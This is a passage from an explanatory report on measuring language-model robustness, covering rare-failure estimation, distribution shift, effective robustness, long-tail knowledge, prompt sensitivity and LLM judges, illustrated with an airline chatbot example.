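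Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Recombining activations usually gives an estimate that is too high, so it is the safer choice for someone who mainly fears missing a catastrophe. It performed best in Parulekar and Liu's tests when underestimates carried a heavy penalty.

These methods are far from usable on a refund chatbot. They require an exact mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for what customers will type. They also estimate the chance of a single token, while a harmful action usually takes a long series of tokens. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, has since found a way to estimate a network's expected output more efficiently than sampling, without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents this method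 for networks with random weights, before any training.

### Blocking the failure outside the model

Testers need far fewer trials if they can prove that most inputs are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines proof with sampling for ordinary programs. If a proof covers everything except a region containing a share $w$ of inputs, and the program fails on a share $p_R$ of that region, the total failure rate is $w\,p_R$. If $w$ is one in 1,000, testers can show that the total rate is below one in a million with about 3,000 failure-free trials inside the region, instead of three million overall.

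Nobody can prove that a large language model will never make a catastrophic mistake, but an airline can sometimes prove that the software around its chatbot prevents one. If the booking system requires the customer to press a confirmation button, for example, the chatbot can't cancel a booking by itself, whatever the customer types. The airline then has to test only the remaining ways to lose a booking, such as a customer pressing the button because the chatbot misdescribed what the button does.

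## Robustness as good performance on unfamiliar and rare inputs

Many researchers call a model robust if it keeps performing well on inputs that its training data covered thinly or not at all. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot about a fare that it has no information on. A confirmation button can stop a cancellation, but it doesn't help the chatbot answer this question.

The argument for this view is that the world keeps changing after a model's training ends. Once an airline's chatbot has been trained, the airline may rename its fares, customers may pick up new slang, and a volcanic eruption may close half of Europe's airspace. A test that resembles the training data measures how well the chatbot handles past conditions, but the airline needs its ability to carry over to new ones.

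Rare inputs matter because there are many kinds of them. If 200 kinds of request each make up one message in 1,000, together they make up a fifth of the airline's traffic. A chatbot that handles only common requests fails on all of these rare ones, which are known as the long tail.

A model can also do well on familiar data for bad reasons. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In popular datasets for this task, words like "not" were a clue that the answer was "contradiction", so models could get many answers right without reading the first sentence. For decades, researchers tested models by splitting a dataset at random into training and test parts. A random split can't reveal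 that a model relies on such a clue, because both parts contain it.

### Inputs never covered and inputs rarely covered

A fare that the airline launched last week is missing from the training data, while bereavement fares appear only rarely. Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between support and density. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and the density is how often it produces each of them. Photographs and sketches differ mostly in density, since both are grids of the same possible pixel values. Texts in two languages can differ in support, because one contains words that the other never uses.

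The two problems need different remedies. If the developers collect ten times as much text from the same period, they will have about ten times as much on bereavement fares, but still nothing on last week's fare.

Whether a text input counts as unfamiliar depends on how testers group inputs into kinds. If each exact string counts separately, almost every customer message is unfamiliar, because most long sentences are new. "Can I bring my late uncle's cello as hand luggage?" may never have been written before, but a model trained on text about hand luggage and cellos has what it needs to answer. A claim that an input is out of distribution (OOD) therefore has to specify what kind of input was missing from the training data.

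### Three ways in which data can shift

The probability of meeting an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$ is

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the input is and $p(y\mid x)$ is how likely each answer is to be correct for it. Either factor can change after training.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, an airline starts flying to Glasgow and gets more questions in Scots, but its refund rules don't change.

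In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes, so the correct answer for the same text changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

In label shift, the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose the chatbot has to guess whether the message "Any news?" is about a cancelled flight. On a normal day, 10% of messages are about cancelled flights. Of the customers who write about one, 30% send exactly these words, compared with 5% of other customers. The chance that the message is about a cancelled flight is then

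$$\frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.05}=40\%.$$

During a storm, 60% of messages are about cancelled flights, and the same calculation gives 90%. The best guess changes from no to yes, although customers with cancelled flights write exactly as they did before.

Terminology varies in ways that can confuse readers who compare papers. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, use "label shift" for what others call concept shift. They also describe a way to avoid this kind of shift, which is to add the missing context to the input. A review that begins with "Mascara:" is a different input from one that begins with "Software:", even if the rest of the text is identical. The airline's prompt adds context by stating the current refund rules, so the model has to follow the stated rule instead of one it learned in training.

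### How many things a generalisation test can probe

Hupkes and colleagues sorted the experiments in 449 papers along five axes, in a taxonomy called GenBench. One axis is the type of generalisation, which has six options. The airline examples are this report's own.

| Type | What the model has to cope with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Familiar parts in new combinations | It knows the rules for pets and for groups, and a group wants to bring pets |
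| Structural | Unfamiliar grammatical forms | A question with three clauses nested inside each other |
| Across tasks | A different job | It has answered questions, and now has to draft an apology |
| Across languages | A different language | A customer writes in Welsh |
| Across domains | A different topic or style | It has seen emails, and now gets social media posts |
| Robustness | The loss of a shortcut that worked in training | Refundable tickets used to have codes starting with R, and no longer do |

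The other axes are the motive for the test, the type of shift, the source of the shifted data (natural or artificial), and the stage at which the shift occurs. The stage matters because developers often train a model twice, first on a huge general collection (pretraining) and then on a smaller set for a particular job (fine-tuning), so a customer's question can be unlike the fine-tuning data but common in the pretraining data.

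Robustness, in a narrow sense, is only one of the six types in the table. People who equate robustness with performance on unfamiliar inputs usually mean most of these types. A good result on one type is little evidence about performance on another.

Hupkes and colleagues also use the category "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers never checked that the test data differed from the training data. Often they couldn't check, because the developer kept the training data secret.

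### Effective robustness

Once testers have chosen a shift, the simplest measure is accuracy on the shifted data. But models that do better on ordinary data usually do better on shifted data too, so a high score may only show that the model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that removes this effect. They plotted the accuracy of 204 image models on shifted pictures against their accuracy on the standard test set, ImageNet. The models trained in the standard way fell close to a line.

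Effective robustness is the vertical distance from that line. If $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the ordinary accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ is the line's prediction, then

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

The line is straight only when the fit replaces accuracy $a$ with the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The fit uses this scale because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely reduces them.

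Suppose the fitted line predicts a shifted accuracy of 78% for models with an ordinary accuracy of 90%, and 66% for models at 80%.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Shifted accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Prediction of the line | 78% | 66% |
| Effective robustness | +2 points | +6 points |

P has higher shifted accuracy, while Q has a smaller drop and higher effective robustness. An airline choosing between them should take P, because it answers more of the unfamiliar questions correctly. Q is more interesting to a researcher, because something in the way it was built makes it lose less accuracy than other models that do about as well on familiar questions. If the same technique worked on P, the resulting model might outperform both.

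Such a technique can also be useless. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's shifted accuracy when developers apply the technique to it. If Q were P after some special training, its relative robustness would be 72 − 80 = −8 points. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected under the shift only because the training had made them less accurate on both ordinary and shifted inputs.

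Of the techniques in the study, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

### What happens when language tests change domain

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) measured the effective robustness of over 350 question-answering models. For *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled 13 out-of-distribution datasets from different domains, covering eight classic language tasks.

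The size of the drop depends heavily on which datasets the testers choose. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large to judge whether Amazon product reviews were positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 91% on other Amazon reviews and 93% on IMDb film reviews, so there was no drop, though the IMDb set is easier because it has no neutral reviews. Accuracy fell to 50% on tweets and 47% on DynaSent, a set of sentences partly written to fool such models.

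Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark, BOSS, favoring test datasets that were unlike the training data and caused large drops in accuracy. For each of five tasks, it has one training dataset and three of these shifted datasets. The relation between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on shifted data varied. It was linear for sentiment analysis and for finding names in text. For questions about a passage, shifted accuracy rose slowly at first as ordinary accuracy improved, then much faster. In one test of detecting toxic comments, shifted accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy rose. An automatic attack had altered the comments in that test, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models with higher ordinary accuracy relied more on the clues the attack removed.

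For natural language inference, the relation was V-shaped, but the evidence for this is weak because every score on the shifted data in the plotted example was between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three answers would score 33%. The falling line for toxic comments and the bend for passage questions are still enough to show that effective robustness is meaningful only when a straight line fits the data well. Otherwise, a model's distance from the line partly measures the poor fit.

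Yuan and colleagues also tested early general-purpose chatbots on BOSS. With a few Amazon reviews in its prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 88% on Amazon reviews, slightly below the specially trained T5-large, but 77% on DynaSent, far above T5-large's 47%. General models probably handled the shift better, but the comparison exaggerates their lead because the researchers had chosen the shifted datasets partly for how badly T5-large did on them.

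Doing unexpectedly well on one shifted dataset doesn't reliably predict doing well on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on natural language inference and repeatedly tested them on seven other datasets during training. At each point they predicted the shifted accuracy from the ordinary accuracy, as effective robustness does, then checked whether the residuals on different datasets rose and fell together. Some pairs moved together for one model and in opposite directions for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern.

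The largest OPT model scored 96% on the dataset it had trained on and 86% on a similar one, but 49.7% on a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, where guessing would score 50%. Testing it on only one of the two unfamiliar datasets could have made it look either robust or no better than guessing. The study covers one task and no model above 32 billion parameters. Scores near 50% also fluctuate mostly by chance, so noise may partly explain the lack of a pattern.

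Narrow training can produce even sharper failures. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B scored 100% on the kinds of task used to tune them. They scored 8.5% and 0.01% on new compositions of those tasks, and zero on tasks further away. Only exact matches counted as correct, so near misses were marked wrong. The experiment is good evidence about what a model learns from a narrow set of examples, but weaker evidence about the broad training behind a commercial chatbot. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion, that language models tolerate small shifts because their training data is so varied, but can fail abruptly on another language or very specialised jargon.

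### Models with different training data

Comparing models by effective robustness requires agreement on which data counts as ordinary. Suppose one supplier trains a chatbot on emails and another trains one on phone call transcripts. Each scores 90% on its own kind of data and 80% on the other's, and both score 76% on chat messages. If emails count as ordinary, the line from the earlier example predicts 78% for the email model and 66% for the phone model. The email model's effective robustness is therefore −2 points and the phone model's is +10. If transcripts count as ordinary and the same line holds, the two results swap.

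*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found this reversal in image models, some trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of pictures with captions. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the comparison was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was based on YFCC accuracy. A model looks more robust when the "ordinary" test is unlike its training data, because its low score on that test lowers the score it is predicted to get on the shifted data, and robustness is measured as how far it exceeds that prediction.

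Their remedy is to use an ordinary test set for each kind of training data and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}=w_1\ln\frac{a_1}{1-a_1}+w_2\ln\frac{a_2}{1-a_2}+b,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary sets, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. On one set of shifted pictures, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 when Shi and colleagues added the second test set.

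This correction affects a well-known claim about CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP greatly improved effective robustness, measured against ImageNet accuracy, and narrowed the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Shi and colleagues found that the gains of CLIP-like models shrink under the new measure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing only the size of a training set does not change effective robustness, while changing its distribution can. High effective robustness may therefore mean that the training data happened to resemble the shifted test.

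The remedy is hard to apply to today's language models. Each company trains on its own mixture of data and rarely publishes it, so outsiders can't build the matching test sets. Yuan and colleagues concede that they can't tell which of their datasets are OOD for a model trained on the web. Such a model may also have already seen the test data. Residuals from a line fitted to GPT, Claude and Gemini models can still show which model does better than expected, but not whether the reason is robustness or different training data.

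### Facts that the training data seldom mentions

Testers usually measure performance on the long tail of rare subjects by sorting questions by how common their subject is and measuring accuracy at each level. There is no agreed cutoff for where the long tail begins. *TailNLG* (2026) ranks entities by how many statements they have in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The top fifth of entities hold 80% of the statements, and the paper counts the rest as the long tail.

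Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

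Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the relevant text did best on the rarest ones. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many matching documents, so those documents had helped cause the model's success. The document count is a rough measure, since only a third of the matching documents they checked contained enough information to answer the question.

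When a model's training data is secret, testers can't count how often a subject appears in it, so they need a substitute. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, an open model with 20 billion parameters got 16% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models knew more about popular subjects but hardly more about obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 also did worse on rare entities than on common ones.

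### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Rarity can also affect tasks that need no obscure facts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task is common online and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They tested this on tasks that a fixed procedure can solve, where likelihood ought to make no difference.

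One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a set number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though neither is harder. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same sentence shifted by 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

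| Task for GPT-4 in 2023 | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher, by likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher, by likelihood of the input | 21% | 11% |

These results come from an old model working without tools. A model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to have seen many examples of a shift of 12. The lesson for test design is more lasting. A chatbot may apply a 24-hour cancellation window correctly because that rule is common online, but get an equally simple 31-hour window wrong, so the airline should test its unusual rules separately.

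### What newer models know

Recent models recall obscure facts much better than earlier ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) had 201 models answer questions from memory at seven levels of obscurity. GPT-5 got 44% right on the sixth level and GPT-5.5 got 67%. On the seventh and most obscure level, the best models got about 22 to 28%, though some of that was luck and a few questions were too easy for the level.

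Li assigned questions to levels partly by which models could answer them, so the levels don't measure rarity alone. The sixth level consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, did not. Some fall in accuracy from level to level is therefore inevitable. But Li did not use GPT-5.5 to set the levels, and it answered two-thirds of the sixth-level questions correctly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale barely helps in the tail.

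Model size still seems to matter more than newer methods. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the overall score, while newer models scored almost no higher than older ones of the same size. Reasoning before answering added 2.3 points on average but nothing at the most obscure level, since a model can't work out a fact such as the year a small museum opened the way it can work out an unfamiliar sum.

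Answering "I don't know" also scores no better than a wrong answer. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals. A customer asking about a bereavement fare would usually prefer a refusal to an invented rule.

A subject's popularity affects some models much more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of known facts about a subject that a model produced, at three levels of popularity.

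| Model | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 6% | 8% |

Llama 4 Scout's recall is flat because it is low for common and rare subjects alike. GPT-5.4 recalled less about rare subjects, but the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75% and 79%, so it mostly left facts out instead of making more up.

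Errors about rare facts are also harder to fix by drawing several answers, which might recover a common fact but will seldom recover a rare one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined cases where small open models were confidently wrong and measured how highly they had ranked the first token of the right answer. Its median rank was about 5 or 6 for common facts. For rare facts, it was 16 in one model and 42 in another.

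*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review, concludes that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rare knowledge persist. Li's results are consistent with this if the remaining failures are on more obscure facts than before.

### Looking the answer up

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if it can look it up. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, a small model given a relevant Wikipedia paragraph beat the far larger GPT-3 on questions about the least popular subjects. Adding a paragraph sometimes made large models worse on popular subjects, because the paragraph could be misleading. The best system looked things up only when the subject was obscure.

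But systems that use search also do worse on obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that looks up information to answer questions about images. It got 74% right when the subject's Wikipedia page had over 10,000 views a month, and 41% when the page had fewer than 100. A second system had nearly the same gap, and the paper attributes this to the collection of documents. However, the collection explains only part of the gap. In a sample of 1,200 errors, the subject was missing from the collection in 26%, and in another 12% it was there but the search failed to find it.

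*With Argus Eyes* (2026) examines how a search system can never return a rare entity's page, even when the page is good. Many search systems turn the question and every document into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. They learn to do this from examples, and they do it best for entities that were common in those examples.

The airline can avoid much of this by putting its bereavement rule in the prompt, so that the chatbot doesn't have to recall the rule or search for it. The chatbot still has to recognise that the rule is relevant when a customer writes about a grandmother's funeral.

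### Accuracy for the worst-served group

An average over customers can hide a group that gets bad answers. Suppose the chatbot is right 97% of the time for fluent speakers, who are 95% of customers, and 60% of the time for everyone else. The average is still 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group,

$$\min_g a_g,$$

where $a_g$ is the accuracy for group $g$. Here it is 60%.

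Hupkes and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy for cases where the training data represents some people badly. Their example is software for detecting toxic comments, which gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" often appeared in toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy counts every error equally, so it doesn't measure catastrophic failure. It also covers only the groups that testers thought to define.

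### Why estimates for rare inputs are noisy

If five in every thousand messages concern bereavement fares, a random test of 1,000 messages will contain about five of them. If the chatbot gets four right, its true accuracy on such questions could be from 28% to 99%, with 95% confidence. To measure an accuracy of around 80% to within five points, the airline would need about 250 questions on the topic, which would mean collecting about 50,000 random messages. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues left out any level of rarity with fewer than 500 questions.

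Chance can make worst-group accuracy misleadingly low, because the measure selects the lowest of several noisy scores. If a chatbot's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 20 test questions, there is a 59% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. A tester who reports only that score would wrongly suggest that the chatbot is weaker on that group than on the others.

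Answer keys are also less reliable for rare facts. When Li checked candidate questions about obscure facts against the web, between 33% and 46% failed. Some others were ambiguous because two people or places shared a name. Li removed or repaired the faults that the checks found.

Testers can make up for the shortage by writing extra questions about rare topics. They then need to know how common each topic is to calculate the overall accuracy, $\sum_g w_g a_g$, where $w_g$ is topic $g$'s share of real use and $a_g$ is the accuracy on that topic. A chatbot that is right on 97% of common requests and 60% of rare ones scores 96.6% overall if rare requests are 1% of use, and 85.9% if they are 30%.

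Page views and document counts estimate how often people read or write about a subject, which may have little to do with the share of chatbot questions about it. For example, few web pages cover a small airline's baggage rules, but customers ask about them every few minutes in the airline's chat window. The airline can count these questions in its own logs. Researchers who compare models for general use mostly can't get such counts, because the companies that hold the logs seldom publish them.

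## Whether sensitivity to wording lies in the model or in the test

If a chatbot's score falls when a tester rewords the questions, either the chatbot answered worse or the scoring missed correct answers. For example, if the tester searches each reply for the word "non-refundable", the correct reply "You can't get your money back on this ticket" counts as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that errors like this account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. Romanou and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, because even leading commercial ones lost accuracy on Brittlebench when the wording changed.

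### Rigid scoring against an LLM judge

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice, while NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA require free-form answers. They put each question, unchanged, into 12 templates, which are fixed texts that go around a question. One multiple-choice template labels the options with letters and specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]". Another labels them with numbers and ends with "I select:".

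They scored the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method was option likelihood. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, without using a written reply, and counts the most probable option as the answer. If the model was about to write "Looking at the choices, B is correct", every option may be very improbable as the next piece of text, and the comparison may be a poor guide to which one the model would choose. For questions about stories, the rigid method counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got half marks if the answer key had "50 years".

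The alternative was to give an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and have it decide whether the two answers matched.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25. With the LLM judge, accuracy averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of only 0.005.

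The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, and the two figures in each row cover the same models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No rigid method | 0.81 |

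The multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models. In a ranking of four, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a correlation of 0.50 means that the ranking on GPQA still changed considerably between templates. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA with all seven models, probably because the commercial models scored higher than the small ones under nearly every template.

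On MATH, a scoring program that simplifies mathematical expressions and recognises equivalent ones gave results as stable as the language-model judge's. The instability comes from scorers that reject correct answers, so a scorer doesn't have to be a language model to avoid it.

Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models, in case newer ones had become less sensitive to wording. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 to 1.8 percentage points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B. Most of the variation between templates had therefore come from the scoring for these models too.

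Whether a test should mark a badly formatted answer wrong depends on how the answer will be used. A customer doesn't care whether the chatbot writes "Option B" or "I'd go for B", but booking software built to read "Option B" may fail on anything else. Format is then part of the robustness target, and a scorer that requires the exact format measures something the airline needs. Scoring a chatbot by option likelihood is harder to defend, because customers see its replies and not the probabilities behind them.

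### Answers that flip while the average stays still

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but their human labels show that individual answers were less stable than the average.

Three undergraduates marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, settling disagreements by majority vote. The replies came from Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. Across the six benchmarks, only 73% of questions got the same result under every template, either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond it was 52%, though with 50 questions the true figure could be from about 38% to 65%.

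Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa ($\kappa$), a measure of agreement that is 0 if templates agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. They treat values above 0.6 as strong evidence that correctness hardly depends on the template. But $\kappa$ converts directly into the brittleness score that Romanou and colleagues use, the share of variation in correctness that occurs within questions. For $n$ templates,

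$$\text{brittleness}=\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\kappa).$$

| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates | $\kappa$ | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% | 0.79 | 19% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 0.77 | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 0.73 | 25% |
| MATH | 68% | 0.79 | 20% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 0.67 | 30% |

The same replies give a $\kappa$ of 0.67, which sounds like good agreement, and a brittleness of 30%, which sounds like a fault. The shares on Brittlebench, which made harsher changes, were similar for the commercial models and higher for most open-weight ones. Hua and colleagues also report a $\kappa$ of 0.81 for all six benchmarks together, higher than for any one of them. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks increases the differences between questions, which raises $\kappa$ even if no answer becomes more stable.

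As in the paraphrase experiments, flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was about 90% and $\kappa$ was 0.77, which implies that two randomly chosen templates would give different results on about 4% of questions. Yet the standard deviation of the average accuracy was only half a percentage point.

### How much of this the annotators could explain

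Some flips could be marking errors, and we can estimate how many from the students' agreement with each other, which was $\kappa$ = 0.91 on GPQA. If their errors were independent and about a third of the replies were correct, each student mislabelled about 2% of replies. Two of the three would be wrong about the same reply in only 0.13% of cases. Over 12 replies, that would affect about 1.5% of questions, far too few to explain the 48% with mixed results.

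The result for NarrativeQA is less clear. The students' $\kappa$ was only 0.69, and by the same calculation about a fifth of questions would have at least one wrong majority vote. These errors could explain roughly half of the mixed results on that benchmark.

The calculation does not detect errors that the students shared. Their instructions were to mark ambiguous replies as wrong, so if Gemma 2 never clearly chose an option, all three would correctly record a failure. Some flips on GPQA may be changes in how clearly the model stated its answer rather than in which answer it gave.

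### How far the two studies disagree

Hua and colleagues changed the template, the text around each question, while Romanou and colleagues mostly changed the question itself by paraphrasing it or adding typos, padding or context. Paraphrasing is the closest of these to changing the template, and it lowered average accuracy by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5. So both studies found that mild rewording usually has little effect on average scores. The large drops in Romanou and colleagues' benchmark, Brittlebench, came mainly from typos, stray spaces and padding, which Hua and colleagues didn't test.

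Brittlebench is also open to their criticism. Its scoring program reads only what the model puts between two answer tags, so a correct reply without the tags counts as wrong. Padding could therefore lower a score by disrupting the reply's format. This may have happened when Llama 3.1 8B scored worse than guessing.

But scoring is unlikely to explain all of Brittlebench's results. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote before its answers, and typos, missing words and extra spaces worsened both the reasoning and the final answers. Adding more typos also lowered the accuracy of two large open models fairly steadily, while adding more spaces or line breaks had irregular effects.

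Faghih and colleagues used an LLM judge to score answers to paraphrased questions and still found many questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others. Hua and colleagues are right that rigid scoring greatly exaggerated how much templates change average scores, but whether a customer gets a correct answer to a single question can still depend on how they word it.

### LLM judges are sensitive to wording too

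Replacing a rigid scorer with an LLM judge could move the sensitivity from the model to the judge. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this point in *JudgeSense*, in reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated each instruction word for word to measure how often a judge's verdict changes without any rewording.

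Bellibatlu and colleagues found lower agreement across wordings than across exact repeats on all four tasks. The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for checking whether a statement is true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After they allowed for weaknesses that judges from the same company may share, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above the 2 points they consider meaningful. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

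These figures probably overstate the problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judge had an easier task. It was given the correct answer, and its instructions stayed the same across templates. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the students' on the three multiple-choice benchmarks ($\kappa$ of 0.98 to 1.00). On NarrativeQA, $\kappa$ was 0.67, so judge error is a greater concern where a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

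Running a judge many times doesn't remove its dependence on the wording of the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts by taking the majority verdict over 20 runs of each. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but majorities over 20 runs are unlikely to differ this often by chance unless the verdicts were close.

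### Rewordings that change the question

An airline may let a passenger cancel a ticket without refunding it, so "Can I cancel my ticket?" and "Can I get a refund?" can have different correct answers. A chatbot that answers yes to the first and no to the second could be right both times, but a careless tester who treats the questions as paraphrases would record the difference as sensitivity to wording.

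Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark because of a mistake in one instruction for checking facts. It reversed the meaning that yes and no had in the instruction it was paired with, so judges that correctly followed both seemed to contradict themselves. This inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. The new version passes automatic checks for such reversals, but no one independent of the team has confirmed that its 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement. The paper includes all the instructions so that readers can check.

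On Brittlebench, the riskiest word-level edits removed needed information from only about 0.2% of the questions checked, far too few to explain drops of 6 to 9 points. Three experts rated the benchmark's paraphrases from 1 to 5, with some deliberately poor ones mixed in, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. But a paraphrase can read well and still change "at most 24 hours" to "less than 24 hours", so a direct check that the correct answer stays the same would be more convincing.

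### Faulty answer keys

A wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable but not more sensitive to wording, because a correct answer is marked wrong under every wording. An ambiguous question can make a model change its answer when reworded, because different wordings may suggest different readings. But ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes, since Faghih and colleagues found that rewording affected ambiguous questions no more than clear ones.

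The airline tasks in *τ-bench* show how much faulty tasks can distort a reliability score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, one more than was found in the audit that Rabanser and colleagues relied on. In nine tasks, the expected actions contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors.

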